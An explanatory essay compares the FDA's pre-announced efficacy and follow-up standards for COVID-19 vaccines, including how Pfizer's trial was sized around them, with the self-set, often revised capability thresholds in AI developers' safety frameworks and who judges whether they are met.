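# Who decides what counts as enough evidence: emergency vaccine approval and AI safety

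## What is an evidence bar, and who can set one?

An evidence bar is a stated result that a developer must show before it may release a product, or before others accept a claim about that product. The bar is external if another body sets it, and self-set if the developer does. COVID-19 vaccines faced an external bar during the pandemic, while the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models mostly face self-set ones.

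On 30 June 2020, before any late-stage trial of a COVID-19 vaccine had reported results, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on how well a vaccine should work. The FDA is the federal agency that decides which medicines and vaccines companies may sell in the United States. Its guidance, which Fox (2020) reported for CNN in *Coronavirus vaccines need to have 50% efficacy or better*, called for a vaccine to cut the risk of disease by at least 50% in a trial, with statistical uncertainty small enough to put the true figure above 30%. A company could plan its trial around those two numbers, and its rivals and critics could later judge the results by them. This was unusual even for medicine. Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Vaccine Should Demonstrate At Least 50% Effectiveness, US FDA Says* reported that the agency appeared to be setting a precedent by naming an efficacy rate for a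 product approval.

In November 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, was checking itself against a threshold that it had written and that nobody outside the company had the power to rule on. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers, among other dangers, AI that speeds up AI research. The company counts that threshold as met when, among other conditions, it observes or expects progress at double the earlier pace, plausibly because of automation. In a technical report dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. A day later it told US securities regulators that the company had met it, because of what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single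 model and the other the direction of the company's research.

### How a vaccine trial produces a number

In a placebo-controlled trial, researchers randomly assign volunteers to get either the vaccine or a placebo, an injection that does nothing against the disease. In a blinded trial, neither the volunteers nor the staff who assess them know who got which. The volunteers then return to ordinary life, and the researchers count how many in each group fall ill. Because the groups were chosen at random, they should be alike in everything except the vaccine, so the vaccine is the most likely explanation for a large difference in illness between them.

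Vaccine efficacy puts that gap into one figure:

Vaccine efficacy = 1 − (risk in the vaccine group ÷ risk in the placebo group)

Suppose each group has 10,000 people, and 100 fall ill on placebo against 40 on the vaccine. The risks are 1% and 0.4%. Dividing 0.4 by 1 gives 0.4, so the efficacy is 1 − 0.4, or 60%. This figure is relative: vaccinated people ran 60% less risk than they would have without the vaccine. People often misread it as meaning that 40% of vaccinated people caught the disease, but in this trial only 0.4% did.

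That 60% is the point estimate, the trial's best guess at the true effect. Another 20,000 volunteers would have given a slightly different count by chance, so statisticians also report a range of true values that would fit the data reasonably well. The bottom of that range is the lower confidence bound. At the usual 95% confidence level, the range here is about 42% to 72%, so the lower bound is about 42%.

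If the trial had only 2,000 people per group, with 20 cases on placebo and 8 on the vaccine, the point estimate would still be 60%. But the lower bound would fall to about 9%, because with so few cases a nearly useless vaccine could have produced the same result by luck. The larger trial would meet both of the FDA's thresholds, while the smaller one would miss the 30% threshold for the lower bound, which sets how sure we must be that the vaccine works. A very large trial could instead miss the 50% threshold for the point estimate, which sets how effective the vaccine must appear. With an estimate of 45% and a lower bound of 40%, the vaccine would clearly work, but not well enough to meet the FDA's standard.

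### When to act, and when enough has been done

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of what the public knows about these companies' evidence bars comes from their safety frameworks, which are published policies describing the capabilities a developer considers dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. At an international summit in South Korea in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set out thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these frameworks have since served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

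Safety frameworks centre on capability thresholds, which describe levels of dangerous ability at which a developer should strengthen its safeguards. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, treat these thresholds as triggers for further safety measures. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, applies to a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The developer may still sell a model that crosses this threshold, but it has to strengthen its safeguards first.

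How much more is needed depends on a separate test, the sufficiency criterion, which is whether the safeguards, or the evidence for them, are good enough to go ahead. For the weapons threshold just described, Anthropic recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. The company expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee that it will. It attaches no number to "strong", and it acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

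The FDA's 50% was a sufficiency criterion, so the vaccine maker knew in 2020 what would count as enough. The agency didn't need a capability threshold, because every vaccine needs its permission before sale, whatever the vaccine can do. Anthropic's 2026 threshold, a doubling of research speed, is not fully comparable because it marks when to do more but leaves open what would then be enough. A developer can specify a capability threshold precisely and still leave the sufficiency criterion vague, even though that criterion determines whether a product is released. Anyone who reads only the thresholds in a safety framework will therefore overestimate how much the framework settles.

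### Five properties of a bar

Saying that a product "had to clear a bar" leaves at least five questions unanswered: who set the bar, whether they set it before the data came in, whether it is public, whether it is measurable, and who decides whether the product has met it. A bar can be reassuring on any one of these points but not on the other four.

In US aviation, the regulator sets the bar: the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to define equivalent limits for AI, though they think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions. In principle, a legislature, a standards body, an insurer or a large customer could also set a bar. But a bar does little merely because an outside body set it. If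 a ministry waited for a company's results, told the company in confidence that its product must be "acceptably safe", and let the company decide whether it was, the ministry's bar would not stop any product.

Committing to a bar before testing helps because anyone who has seen a result can set the bar just below it. But a bar set in advance may still constrain nobody. For example, a developer's safety team might write a memo a week before testing, agreeing to release the model if the team feels "comfortable" afterwards, and then lock the memo in a drawer. A bar can also change after it is set. Anthropic revised its AI-research threshold in April 2026 and again on 8 July, explaining that the idea had proved difficult to turn into a workable test. The July revision excluded a case in which AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace stays flat or slows.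 A company can have good reasons for such a change and still be changing a bar that it is about to measure itself against.

Publishing an evidence bar doesn't always let outsiders check whether it has been met. A company could finish its tests, then announce on its website that it releases only models with "robust safeguards" and that its new model has them. Readers would know the standard, but it would be too vague for them to test the claim. Even a more precise public bar is of limited use when the evidence stays private. The nonprofit evaluator METR spent months examining Anthropic's data on research speed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. Very few people can therefore check the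 company's position against its published threshold.

An evidence bar is measurable if two people with the same data would apply it in the same way. A measurable bar can still be a bad one. If a team sees its model score 38% on an internal hacking exam and then privately sets the limit at 40%, the model is clearly under the limit, but the limit is worthless as a safeguard. Including a number in a bar also doesn't guarantee that anyone can measure what the number refers to. A vaccine trial counts sick people in two groups. Applying Anthropic's doubling requires estimating how fast AI would have progressed without help from AI, and there is no comparison group that shows this.

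Because the threshold is so hard to measure, careful readers disagree about whether it has been crossed, and the choice of judge can settle the answer. Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two in its August risk report. Zinner reports that METR calculated from the private version that the company's own figures implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed low catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, then concluded from METR's later assessment that Anthropic had already crossed it by November. Cotra works at METR but was writing independently, without access to the unredacted material.

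An outside judge is a person or body, independent of the developer, that decides whether a bar has been met, rather than only advising. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. METR could examine the evidence and publish a disagreement, but it could not overrule them, so it is a reviewer rather than an outside judge. Anthropic itself writes in the policy that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to determine which safety arguments are adequate, across all the relevant developers.

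An outside judge is little help, however, without an agreed standard to apply. Suppose a company finishes testing, then hires an independent auditor and asks in confidence whether its safeguards are "reasonable", a word the company chose only after the tests were done. The auditor can say no, but has no agreed standard to cite when the company objects. For vaccines, the FDA both set the bar and judged the results. These roles can also be split. A legislature could set a number and leave auditors to apply it, or a developer could write its own bar and bind itself to an outsider's verdict.

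A White House order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review in which the US government may examine the most capable AI models for up to 30 days before release, focusing on cyberattack abilities and other national-security concerns, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Another law firm, Paul, Weiss, noted that the benchmarks for deciding which models qualify would be classified, and that the government might never release them. The administration finished the framework in August but had not published it by mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the things outsiders did not know. Outsiders cannot tell whether a secret bar is exact or was fixed well in advance, so two of the entries for this review in the table below are "unknown" rather than "no". The middle column uses Anthropic's policy as its example; other developers' frameworks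 differ in detail.

| Property | FDA's vaccine bar, 2020 | A developer's safety framework, 2026 | US classified AI review, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets it? | The FDA (external) | The developer (self-set) | The US government (external) |
| Fixed before the data? | Yes | Partly: written in advance, but revised often | Unknown |
| Public? | Yes | The wording is; much of the evidence is not | No |
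| Measurable? | Yes: two numbers from a trial | Partly: some thresholds include numbers, but "a strong argument" has none | Unknown |
| Who judges that it is met? | The FDA | The developer's own executives; outsiders may comment | The US government |

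## What did the FDA require of COVID-19 vaccines, and did it keep to it?

The FDA's June 2020 guidance gave the 50% figure in one line. Most of its roughly twenty pages covered manufacturing, animal studies and trial design. *Development, authorization and licensure of vaccines to prevent COVID-19* (2020), an FDA briefing paper for the agency's outside advisers, contains the full text. The guidance dealt mainly with licences, meaning full approval. The FDA returned to emergency use in a second guidance document that October, after a public row with the White House. It kept its numerical requirements for new vaccines while the emergency lasted, and dropped the best-known one in October 2023.

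### The June 2020 guidance

The FDA advised companies to meet its 50% and 30% thresholds in large, blinded, placebo-controlled trials. It wanted the lower confidence bound to be "alpha-adjusted". Researchers often check the data before a trial is over, which is called an interim analysis, and each extra check raises the chance of getting a good-looking result by luck. Alpha adjustment compensates for this by widening the confidence range. The FDA applied the same test to interim analyses as to the final one, so a company could not stop its trial early by meeting an easier test.

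Companies had some choice about what the 50% measured. A trial could count either people who fell ill with confirmed COVID-19 or everyone who caught the virus, with or without symptoms. To keep results comparable, the FDA recommended that every trial also report one standard measure, a positive test plus at least one of eleven listed symptoms, ranging from fever to a runny nose. It suggested, but did not require, that companies consider making their trials large enough to test protection against severe disease. For these secondary measures, any lower bound above zero might be enough if the vaccine had first passed on its main measure.

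The FDA asked for no more safety data than it would for any other preventive vaccine. It expected data on at least 3,000 people who had received the dose the company meant to sell, with at least six months of follow-up for serious problems. A group of that size can reveal only fairly common reactions. If none of 3,000 people has a given reaction, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000, but a reaction that affects one person in 100,000 would almost certainly not show up. The FDA acknowledged this limit and told companies to plan their safety monitoring before the vaccine went on sale. It also expected the efficacy trials to include far more than 3,000 people.

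None of this was legally binding. In FDA guidance, "should" marks a recommendation, and a company may take another approach if it satisfies the statutes. In practice, a company that ignored the 50% efficacy figure would have spent a fortune on a trial whose result the FDA had already called inadequate, and the FDA would then have ruled on its application. The FDA was also free to accept a vaccine with 45% efficacy, though the public could have seen that this fell below its published figure.

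### A higher bar than the law required

Neither of the laws behind these decisions contains a percentage. For a licence, a company must demonstrate that its vaccine is "safe, pure and potent", and the FDA decides what that takes. For an emergency use authorization (EUA), which lets people use an unapproved product during a declared emergency, the law is looser still. The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020), the October guidance, lists four conditions:

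- The virus can cause a serious or life-threatening disease.
- It is reasonable to believe, on all the available evidence, that the product "may be effective" against that disease.
- The product's known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks.
- No adequate, approved alternative is available.

For the second condition, the statute requires evidence from well-controlled trials only "if available", so the FDA can lawfully authorize a product that nobody has tested in such a trial. But the statute does not require the agency to authorize a product that meets the four conditions, so the FDA could ask for more evidence.

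The FDA asked for much more from COVID-19 vaccines. It wanted at least one well-designed, large, late-stage (Phase 3) trial that showed safety and efficacy "in a clear and compelling manner". It repeated the 50% and 30% figures from June. A company also had to show that its factories could make the vaccine consistently, generally with at least three test batches from each. The FDA reasoned that a vaccine goes to millions of people, many of them healthy, who have more to lose from a bad product than a patient who is already seriously ill. It wrote that the same recommendations would not necessarily apply to COVID-19 treatments.

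The October guidance added two expectations to those in the June guidance. The better known was a median follow-up of at least two months after the last dose, meaning that at least half of the volunteers had to be two months or more past their final dose. *Licensure and Emergency Use Authorization of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (Fink, 2020), a presentation by Doran Fink, a senior FDA vaccine official, gives two reasons. First, the uncommon but serious reactions plausibly linked to vaccines have historically mostly begun within six weeks of vaccination. Second, the body's general defences are more active soon after an injection and may provide some of the early protection, so two months gives time to see whether the longer-lasting immune response is protecting people.

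The other addition concerned severe cases. In animal studies of some vaccines against related coronaviruses, vaccinated animals had developed lung damage when researchers later exposed them to the virus, and in the 1960s a vaccine against a different respiratory virus had made infected children sicker. The FDA wanted to know that COVID-19 vaccines did not make the disease worse, and said that five or more severe cases in the placebo group would generally be enough to tell. If vaccination made no difference to severe disease and the two groups were equal in size, each severe case would be equally likely to occur in either group, so five cases would all fall in the placebo group only one time in 32. Five severe cases in the placebo group would therefore be reassuring if there were none in the vaccine group, but alarming if there were eight.

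Fink told the FDA's advisers on 22 October that the agency could be flexible about the number of severe cases. Mezher (2020) reported in *FDA’s COVID-19 vaccine adcomm raises questions as first readouts loom* that fewer than five might be enough if the efficacy estimate and its lower bound were both exceptionally high and none of the severe cases had occurred in the vaccine group. This exception was narrow, and Fink announced it before any company had results. By contrast, Fink's slides describe two months as the minimum that could support an authorization.

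The FDA expected companies to keep collecting placebo-controlled data for as long as feasible after an emergency authorization, and to apply for a full licence as soon as possible. But Pfizer told the agency that it would want to offer its vaccine to eligible volunteers in the placebo group, while Janssen, the vaccine arm of Johnson & Johnson, warned that revealing who had received the vaccine and who the placebo could damage the studies.

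The FDA also planned to put each application before its outside advisers in an open meeting and to post the briefing papers at least two business days earlier. The advisers do not make the decision, but they could compare the results with the published standard in public.

### Why 50%?

A week after the guidance appeared, Peter Marks, who ran the FDA centre responsible for vaccines, said of the 50% threshold, "Can we show you some calculation of how we got there? No" (Mezher, 2020, *Marks on COVID-19 vaccine efficacy, EUAs and challenge trials*). The figure reflected what the agency thought it could tolerate. If the threshold were much lower, the lower bound would fall to a level at which the vaccine might do very little. If it were 70% or 80%, there might be no vaccine until the virus had already spread through most of the population.

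Marks thought that eradicating the virus would probably take a vaccine that was about 70% effective, given to at least 70% of people. That would protect about half the population (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). With the same uptake, a vaccine that only just met the FDA's 50% minimum would protect about a third (0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35). The agency set its minimum below what the head of its own vaccine centre thought the country needed, because it judged that waiting for a better vaccine could do more harm.

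One could make the same argument for a less effective vaccine. A vaccine that was 40% effective would still have spared many people the disease when no other vaccine was available. The FDA answered that a weak vaccine could do more harm than good. People who believed themselves protected might drop other precautions. A weak vaccine already in use could also make a better one harder to develop and test, because volunteers who can get a working vaccine are less willing to risk a placebo.

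Fink's third concern was "bio-creep", in which each new vaccine is slightly less effective than the last. Once a vaccine is in wide use, it may no longer be ethical to give anyone a placebo, so researchers compare the next vaccine with the existing one and require only that it not be much worse. The June guidance allowed such comparisons if the data ruled out a risk of disease more than 10% higher than with the older vaccine. Suppose the first vaccine is 50% effective and each successor leaves people with 8% more risk than the one before it. Each could pass a large enough trial, but efficacy would fall from 50% to 46%, then 42%, then 37%. If the first vaccine were 95% effective, the same three steps would lower efficacy only to about 94%. A high standard for the first vaccine therefore prevents much of the later decline.

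The number of companies developing vaccines also mattered. If the FDA had required only a lower bound above zero, a useless vaccine would have had about a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. With ten useless vaccines in trials, the chance of at least one passing would have been about 22%. Raising the bound to 30% makes that very unlikely, but this argument supports a demanding lower bound more than it supports 30% in particular.

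The advisers who pressed the FDA in October were more concerned about what the 50% efficacy threshold measured than about its size. Michael Kurilla of the National Institutes of Health doubted the value of halving symptomatic disease when nobody had shown that the vaccines would prevent infection. His NIH colleague Luigi Notarangelo objected that the standard measures leaned towards mild illness and that most of the symptoms were subjective. Philip Krause, a senior FDA vaccine official, replied that trials designed around severe disease might need to be almost ten times as big, and that "we would never get a vaccine" that way. He also said that no known vaccine worked against mild disease without working better against severe disease, so a vaccine that halved mild illness would very likely reduce severe illness by more than half.

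Much of the case for the FDA's 50% threshold depends on Krause's second point, which is an empirical claim. If it holds, 50% efficacy against symptoms of any severity is a cautious stand-in for protection against hospitalization, which is what most people wanted. Otherwise, a COVID-19 vaccine could have met the threshold mainly by preventing mild illness. The FDA did not rely on the claim alone, since it also expected some data on severe disease before authorizing a vaccine.

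The FDA could use science to estimate how large a trial each standard would need, how often a poor vaccine would pass, and roughly how efficacy would affect the spread of the virus. It could not determine scientifically how many weeks of delay a better vaccine was worth, or how much a false sense of security should count against a modest benefit. A careful regulator could have defended a threshold of 45% or 60% on the same evidence. The choice of 50% was mostly a policy judgement, made by officials who understood the science and said openly that they had no formula. The exact figure was less useful to companies than the FDA's decision to choose one and publish it.

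### The dispute over two months of follow-up

The White House's dispute with the FDA was about time, and nobody there seems to have objected to the 50% threshold. In September 2020 Marks and the FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, indicated that guidance on emergency use was coming, and the Washington Post and other outlets reported that the agency was considering a median follow-up of two months. President Donald Trump had often said that a vaccine could arrive before the election on 3 November. Medical Xpress' *US agency wants 2 months safety data before approving COVID-19 vaccine* (2020) concluded that the new standard made this unlikely.

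According to TribLive, Pfizer's late-stage trial began in late July, and volunteers were to take their second dose a month after the first. Even the first volunteers would not reach two months after their second dose until late October. The standard required half of the volunteers to get that far, and Pfizer estimated that it would still be enrolling its 30,000th person in the third week of September. The company had expected efficacy results in late October. The two-month requirement therefore ruled out applying at about the time of the election, which might have been possible with one month of follow-up.

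Accounts differ on whether the White House blocked the guidance. RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* describes reports that it had. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Industry backs clear FDA standards for COVID vaccine authorization* (2020) put the delay at several weeks and attributed it to opposition within the administration. Two administration officials, speaking anonymously, told New Hampshire Public Radio (2020) that the guidance had gone through the normal review and nobody had blocked it. The accounts may differ mainly over what counts as blocking, since a review that lasted past the election would have had much the same effect as a refusal.

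On 6 October, the FDA posted the briefing paper for its advisers' meeting, more than two weeks before the meeting took place. An appendix summarised the advice the agency had already given individual companies about emergency use, including the two months, the five severe cases and the efficacy figures. Anyone could now read the standard, whether or not the White House cleared the formal guidance. The FDA issued that guidance a few hours later, with almost the same wording.

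Late that night Trump complained on Twitter that the new rules would make it harder to get vaccines approved before election day, and called them "just another political hit job", as Roll Call reported. He objected to the delay but did not address the FDA's medical reasons for choosing two months, which Marks explained in public that week. *Marks sheds more light on COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance* (Mezher, 2020) reports that Marks named conditions such as Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, and said they tend to appear within six weeks to two months of vaccination. The agency had picked a point by which most volunteers would be past that period. Marks conceded that the choice was "not perfect", and said that monitoring would continue after any authorization.

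Most of the recorded criticism from independent experts was that two months was too short, which suggests that the FDA was not trying to hold up a vaccine for political reasons. Sheldon Toubman, the consumer representative among the FDA's advisers, asked whether two months was "a little short" and noted that the World Health Organization recommended three for its own emergency listing. Amanda Cohn of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention worried more about rare reactions that might come later than about reactions within the two months, and asked whether the period could be too short to show that protection soon wore off. The FDA (2020) reported broad agreement at the meeting that the evidence for an emergency authorization should not fall below the October standard, with some advisers concerned that two months was not enough. *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* (Krause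 and Gruber, 2020), published in a medical journal that month, defended strict criteria on the ground that public confidence in any authorized vaccine would depend on them.

The companies did not fight the standard. They had already received most of it in private, so publishing it changed little for them. TribLive noted that before the guidance came out, Johnson & Johnson seemed to be planning on two months of safety data. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, predicted that companies would comply because they cared most about the public seeing the FDA's role in the process affirmed. By 23 October, Pfizer had said it could apply in November.

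The FDA did not lower its efficacy standard to suit the election or the results, and the vaccines it authorized from December 2020 onwards comfortably exceeded both efficacy thresholds. The follow-up rule is a less clear example of a standard set in advance than the 50% threshold, because companies first heard about it privately and the public saw it only after several trials had begun. But it was written down before any of those trials had reported results, so neither the FDA nor a company could have fitted it to a known result.

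### From 50% to "appropriately justified"

The FDA always intended to make some later decisions without a new 50% result. In October 2020 Fink explained that once a trial had shown that a vaccine protected one group, such as adults, the agency might infer protection in another, such as children, by comparing immune responses. It took a similar approach to vaccines that companies altered to match new variants. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Sets Immunogenicity Bar High For Changes To COVID-19 Vaccines* reported that the share of people with an immune response to a modified vaccine must not be more than 10% below the share for the original.

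This changed the kind of evidence the FDA required. In June 2020 it had said that no laboratory measure was yet good enough to predict protection, so it wanted trials that counted sick people. A modified vaccine could rely on the original's trial, and the antibody test only had to show that the change had not made the vaccine much worse. That standard also made bio-creep possible again. The FDA later tightened it. Pink Sheet's *Modified COVID Vaccines* describes a revision under which antibody levels against the targeted variant had to be clearly higher than those the original vaccine produced.

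The FDA kept the 50% minimum for entirely new vaccines until October 2023. *Development and Licensure of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2023) then replaced the numerical minimums for the efficacy estimate and its lower bound with a requirement that both be "appropriately justified". It made the same change to the 10% limit for comparisons with an existing vaccine. It kept the figure of 3,000 vaccinated people and the preference for blinded, placebo-controlled trials.

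*US FDA Removes Minimum Efficacy Bar For COVID-19 Vaccines* (Gingery, 2023) linked the revision to the end of the public health emergency. The FDA had promised in 2020 to revisit the guidance when the emergency ended, though it had also said it expected its recommendations to still apply afterwards. By then, the FDA had also revised its October 2020 guidance on emergency use several times. According to Mondaq (2023), it had announced in March that it would let that guidance lapse on 7 November 2023 unless something replaced it.

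The FDA did not explain in the statistical section of the new guidance why it had dropped the numbers. A plausible scientific reason is that immunity had become much more common. In 2020, a placebo trial compared vaccinated people with people who mostly had no immunity. By 2023, most volunteers would already have been vaccinated or infected, so a new vaccine could add much less protection, and a useful booster might fall well short of 50% efficacy. Keeping the threshold set in 2020 could therefore have excluded good vaccines.

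The change still had a drawback, because outsiders can no longer predict or check the FDA's ruling from the published standard alone. Under the 2023 text, a company proposes a figure with its reasons, and the FDA, still the outside judge, decides whether the reasons are good enough. A company that proposed 35% for a booster trial might have an excellent case, but the public would have no agreed figure to compare the 35% with.

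### The standards of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, the FDA restored part of its old standard, but only for some people. *FDA unveils new COVID-19 framework, restricting shots to elderly and high-risk people* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that Vinay Prasad, who had recently taken over Marks's old post, announced the new policy on 20 May. To win approval for healthy people under 65, a company would now need a randomized, placebo-controlled trial. In earlier years, the FDA had accepted evidence of immune response for updated boosters, according to KFF's *How Could FDA’s New Guidance Affect COVID-19 Vaccination Coverage in the U.S.?* (2025). The policy did not require the new trials for people 65 and over, or for younger people with a condition that puts them at higher risk.

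In a published commentary, Prasad and the FDA's new commissioner, Martin Makary, described the trials they had in mind. The main measure would be symptomatic COVID-19, with hospital admissions and deaths as secondary measures. Patient Care Online's *FDA Narrows COVID-19 Vaccine Access to High-Risk Groups* lists a salt-water placebo and six months of follow-up, three times the minimum median the FDA set in October 2020. CIDRAP's *FDA significantly limits COVID-19 vaccine recommendations* quotes the efficacy target, a lower confidence bound "ideally above 30%".

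The 30% figure is the same as in 2020, but it would be harder to meet now. The placebo group would consist largely of people with some existing immunity, so fewer of them would fall ill and a trial would have to be larger or longer to reach the same certainty. However, the word "ideally" leaves the FDA free to accept less. Prasad did not expect companies to repeat such trials for each year's update. Fierce Pharma's *FDA lays out stricter COVID vaccine policy in pivot from 'one-size-fits-all' approach* quotes him as seeing an obligation "every few years".

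The approvals that followed rested on more than one kind of evidence. In May 2025 the FDA fully approved Novavax's vaccine for people aged 65 and over and for those aged 12 to 64 with at least one high-risk condition, according to Roll Call's *FDA won’t approve COVID shot for healthy, non-elderly population* (2025). That month it also approved a new Moderna vaccine for the same groups. Moderna had tested it against its own older vaccine, without a placebo group. Fierce Pharma's *Moderna's next-gen COVID shot gets FDA backing with some limitations* reports that, in a trial of about 11,400 people, the new vaccine was no worse than the old one and cut the risk of disease by a further 9.3%. Comparisons of this kind had raised the worry about bio-creep in 2020, though here the newer vaccine did slightly better.

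In August 2026 the FDA approved Pfizer, Moderna and Novavax vaccines updated for a newer variant, XFG, again for high-risk groups (Dillinger, 2026, *FDA approves updated COVID-19 vaccines*). The restrictions are the same as the year before (Pharmaphorum, 2026, *FDA approves new COVID shots*). The evidence a company needs in 2026 therefore depends on whom it wants to vaccinate. The FDA can approve a familiar vaccine with an updated strain for older and high-risk people without a new placebo trial, but it requires one before approving the same vaccine for a healthy 40-year-old.

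## How did a fixed target change the vaccine trials?

A company planning a trial in the summer of 2020 had to work out from the FDA's two percentages how many volunteers would need to get sick. In its June guidance, the FDA asked companies to base the size of a trial, and the timing of any early checks, on the success criteria and on realistic estimates of how well the vaccine would work and how fast volunteers would fall ill. Anyone with some knowledge of probability could do the calculation before the first injection.

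### From percentages to cases

Suppose the two groups in a trial are equal in size, and a fraction r of the placebo group falls ill. With a vaccine of efficacy VE, a fraction (1 − VE) × r of the vaccine group falls ill. The vaccine group's share of all the cases is then:

Share = (1 − VE) × r ÷ [r + (1 − VE) × r] = (1 − VE) ÷ (2 − VE)

Because r cancels out, the vaccine group's share of cases depends on the vaccine's efficacy, not on how widely the virus is spreading. If the vaccine is useless, each group has half the cases. At 30% efficacy the vaccine group's share is 0.7 ÷ 1.7, or 41%. At 50% it is 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or a third, and at 95% it is just under 5%. Statisticians can judge a vaccine from the split of cases, much as they could judge whether a coin is biased by tossing it many times.

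Pfizer and BioNTech planned their final analysis for the point when 164 volunteers had fallen ill. An efficacy estimate of at least 50% required at least twice as many cases in the placebo group as in the vaccine group. A split of 54 to 110 gives 50.9%, while 55 to 109 gives 49.5%, so the vaccine group could have at most 54 cases.

For the lower bound to be above 30% at the usual confidence level, a vaccine with a true efficacy of 30% must have less than a 2.5% chance of producing a result at least as good as the trial's. Such a vaccine would on average leave 67 or 68 of the 164 cases in the vaccine group. The chance of 54 or fewer is about 2%, and the chance of 55 or fewer is nearly 3%, so the limit is again 54. At this trial size, the FDA's two requirements are therefore almost equivalent.

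*A Phase 1/2/3, Placebo-Controlled, Randomized, Observer-Blind, Dose-Finding Study*, the protocol that set out the methods of Pfizer's trial in advance, allows at most 53 cases in the vaccine group, which gives an estimated efficacy of 52.3%. Checking the data early lowered the limit by roughly one case. To pass, the trial had to show a high enough probability that true efficacy exceeded 30%. A single analysis would usually have required a probability of 97.5%, but Pfizer planned several analyses and so required 98.6% at the last one. The test did not need to include the FDA's 50% threshold, because any result that passed would have an estimate above 50%.

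Which of the two conditions is harder to meet depends on the number of cases. With only 62 cases, and no adjustment for early checks, the vaccine group could have at most 17 of them and still keep the lower bound above 30%. That split gives an estimated efficacy of 62%, so the lower bound is harder to meet than the 50% minimum. With 400 cases, a vaccine could satisfy the lower bound with an estimate of only about 44%, so the 50% minimum would determine whether it passed.

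Pfizer also calculated how likely vaccines with different levels of true efficacy were to pass. A vaccine with a true efficacy of 30% had a 2.1% chance of success over the whole trial. At 60% the chance was 87%, and at 70% it was above 99.9%. A vaccine with a true efficacy of exactly 50% would have passed only 44% of the time, because its results would have been as likely to fall below 50% as above. Since the FDA's minimum applied to the trial result, a company needed a vaccine with a true efficacy noticeably above the minimum to be confident of passing.

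### Waiting for cases, and looking early

Pfizer's trial was event-driven, which means that researchers waited for a set number of cases before producing the main result, however long that took. They did so because the cases carry nearly all of the information about efficacy. Researchers can learn very little from five cases, even in a trial of 40,000 people. Companies enrolled tens of thousands of volunteers mainly to shorten the wait. In Pfizer's final analysis, fewer than one in 200 of the people included in the main result had fallen ill.

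A trial of a more effective vaccine takes longer to reach a fixed number of cases, because fewer people in the vaccine group fall ill. If the placebo groups fall ill at the same rate, a trial of a 95% effective vaccine takes about 43% longer to reach 164 cases than a trial of a 50% effective one.

Waiting for the last case can also waste time or even cause harm if the answer is already clear. Pfizer therefore planned four interim analyses, at which statisticians would check the split of cases so far between the vaccine and placebo groups against limits set in advance. The table lists the protocol's limits.

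| Total cases | Success: most cases allowed in the vaccine group | Efficacy estimate at that limit | Futility: fewest vaccine-group cases that suggest stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 6 | 76.9% | 15 |
| 62 | 15 | 68.1% | 26 |
| 92 | 25 | 62.7% | 35 |
| 120 | 35 | 58.8% | none |
| 164 (final) | 53 | 52.3% | none |

The early limits are strict because a few cases can, by chance, change a small count a lot. At each interim analysis, Pfizer required a probability above 99.5% that true efficacy exceeded 30%. It defined futility as a less than 5% chance that the trial would succeed. The company described both limits as nonbinding, so crossing one did not oblige it to stop.

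The researchers had a separate rule in case the vaccine made COVID-19 worse. They calculated the chance of a split of severe cases at least as bad for the vaccine group as the one observed, assuming the vaccine made no difference. If that chance was 5% or less, they were to stop enrolling people. Five severe cases, all in the vaccine group, would have been enough, because that would happen by chance about 3% of the time (one in 32).

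Someone has to see the split to apply these rules, and it should not be the people running the trial. Staff who knew the vaccine was doing badly might treat borderline illnesses differently or look for reasons to change the plan. Large trials therefore use an independent data monitoring board, a small group of outside experts who see the unblinded results and advise the company. The FDA had recommended such a board, chiefly to watch for safety problems. Pfizer allowed only external members on its monitoring board and had a separate team of statisticians prepare the figures.

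*Pfizer and BioNTech take the lead after study shows their vaccine prevents* (Langreth, Kresge and Griffin, 2020) describes how the board's statistician and four infectious-disease experts first reviewed the results in a closed video session on 8 November 2020. Almost everyone at Pfizer was still blinded. The board then brought company representatives onto the call and told them that the vaccine had easily met its goal. The decision to authorize the vaccine remained with the FDA.

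Moderna, an American company with a similar type of vaccine, set a different early test. According to the trade publication Drug Discovery and Development, it planned a first look at 53 cases and wanted an efficacy above 75%. That was stricter than the FDA's bar alone required, since at 53 cases an estimate of about 64% would put the unadjusted lower bound above 30%. The FDA let companies decide whether to set a hard early test, which reduces the chance of stopping early but allows a more lenient test at the end.

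### Why Pfizer dropped its first look

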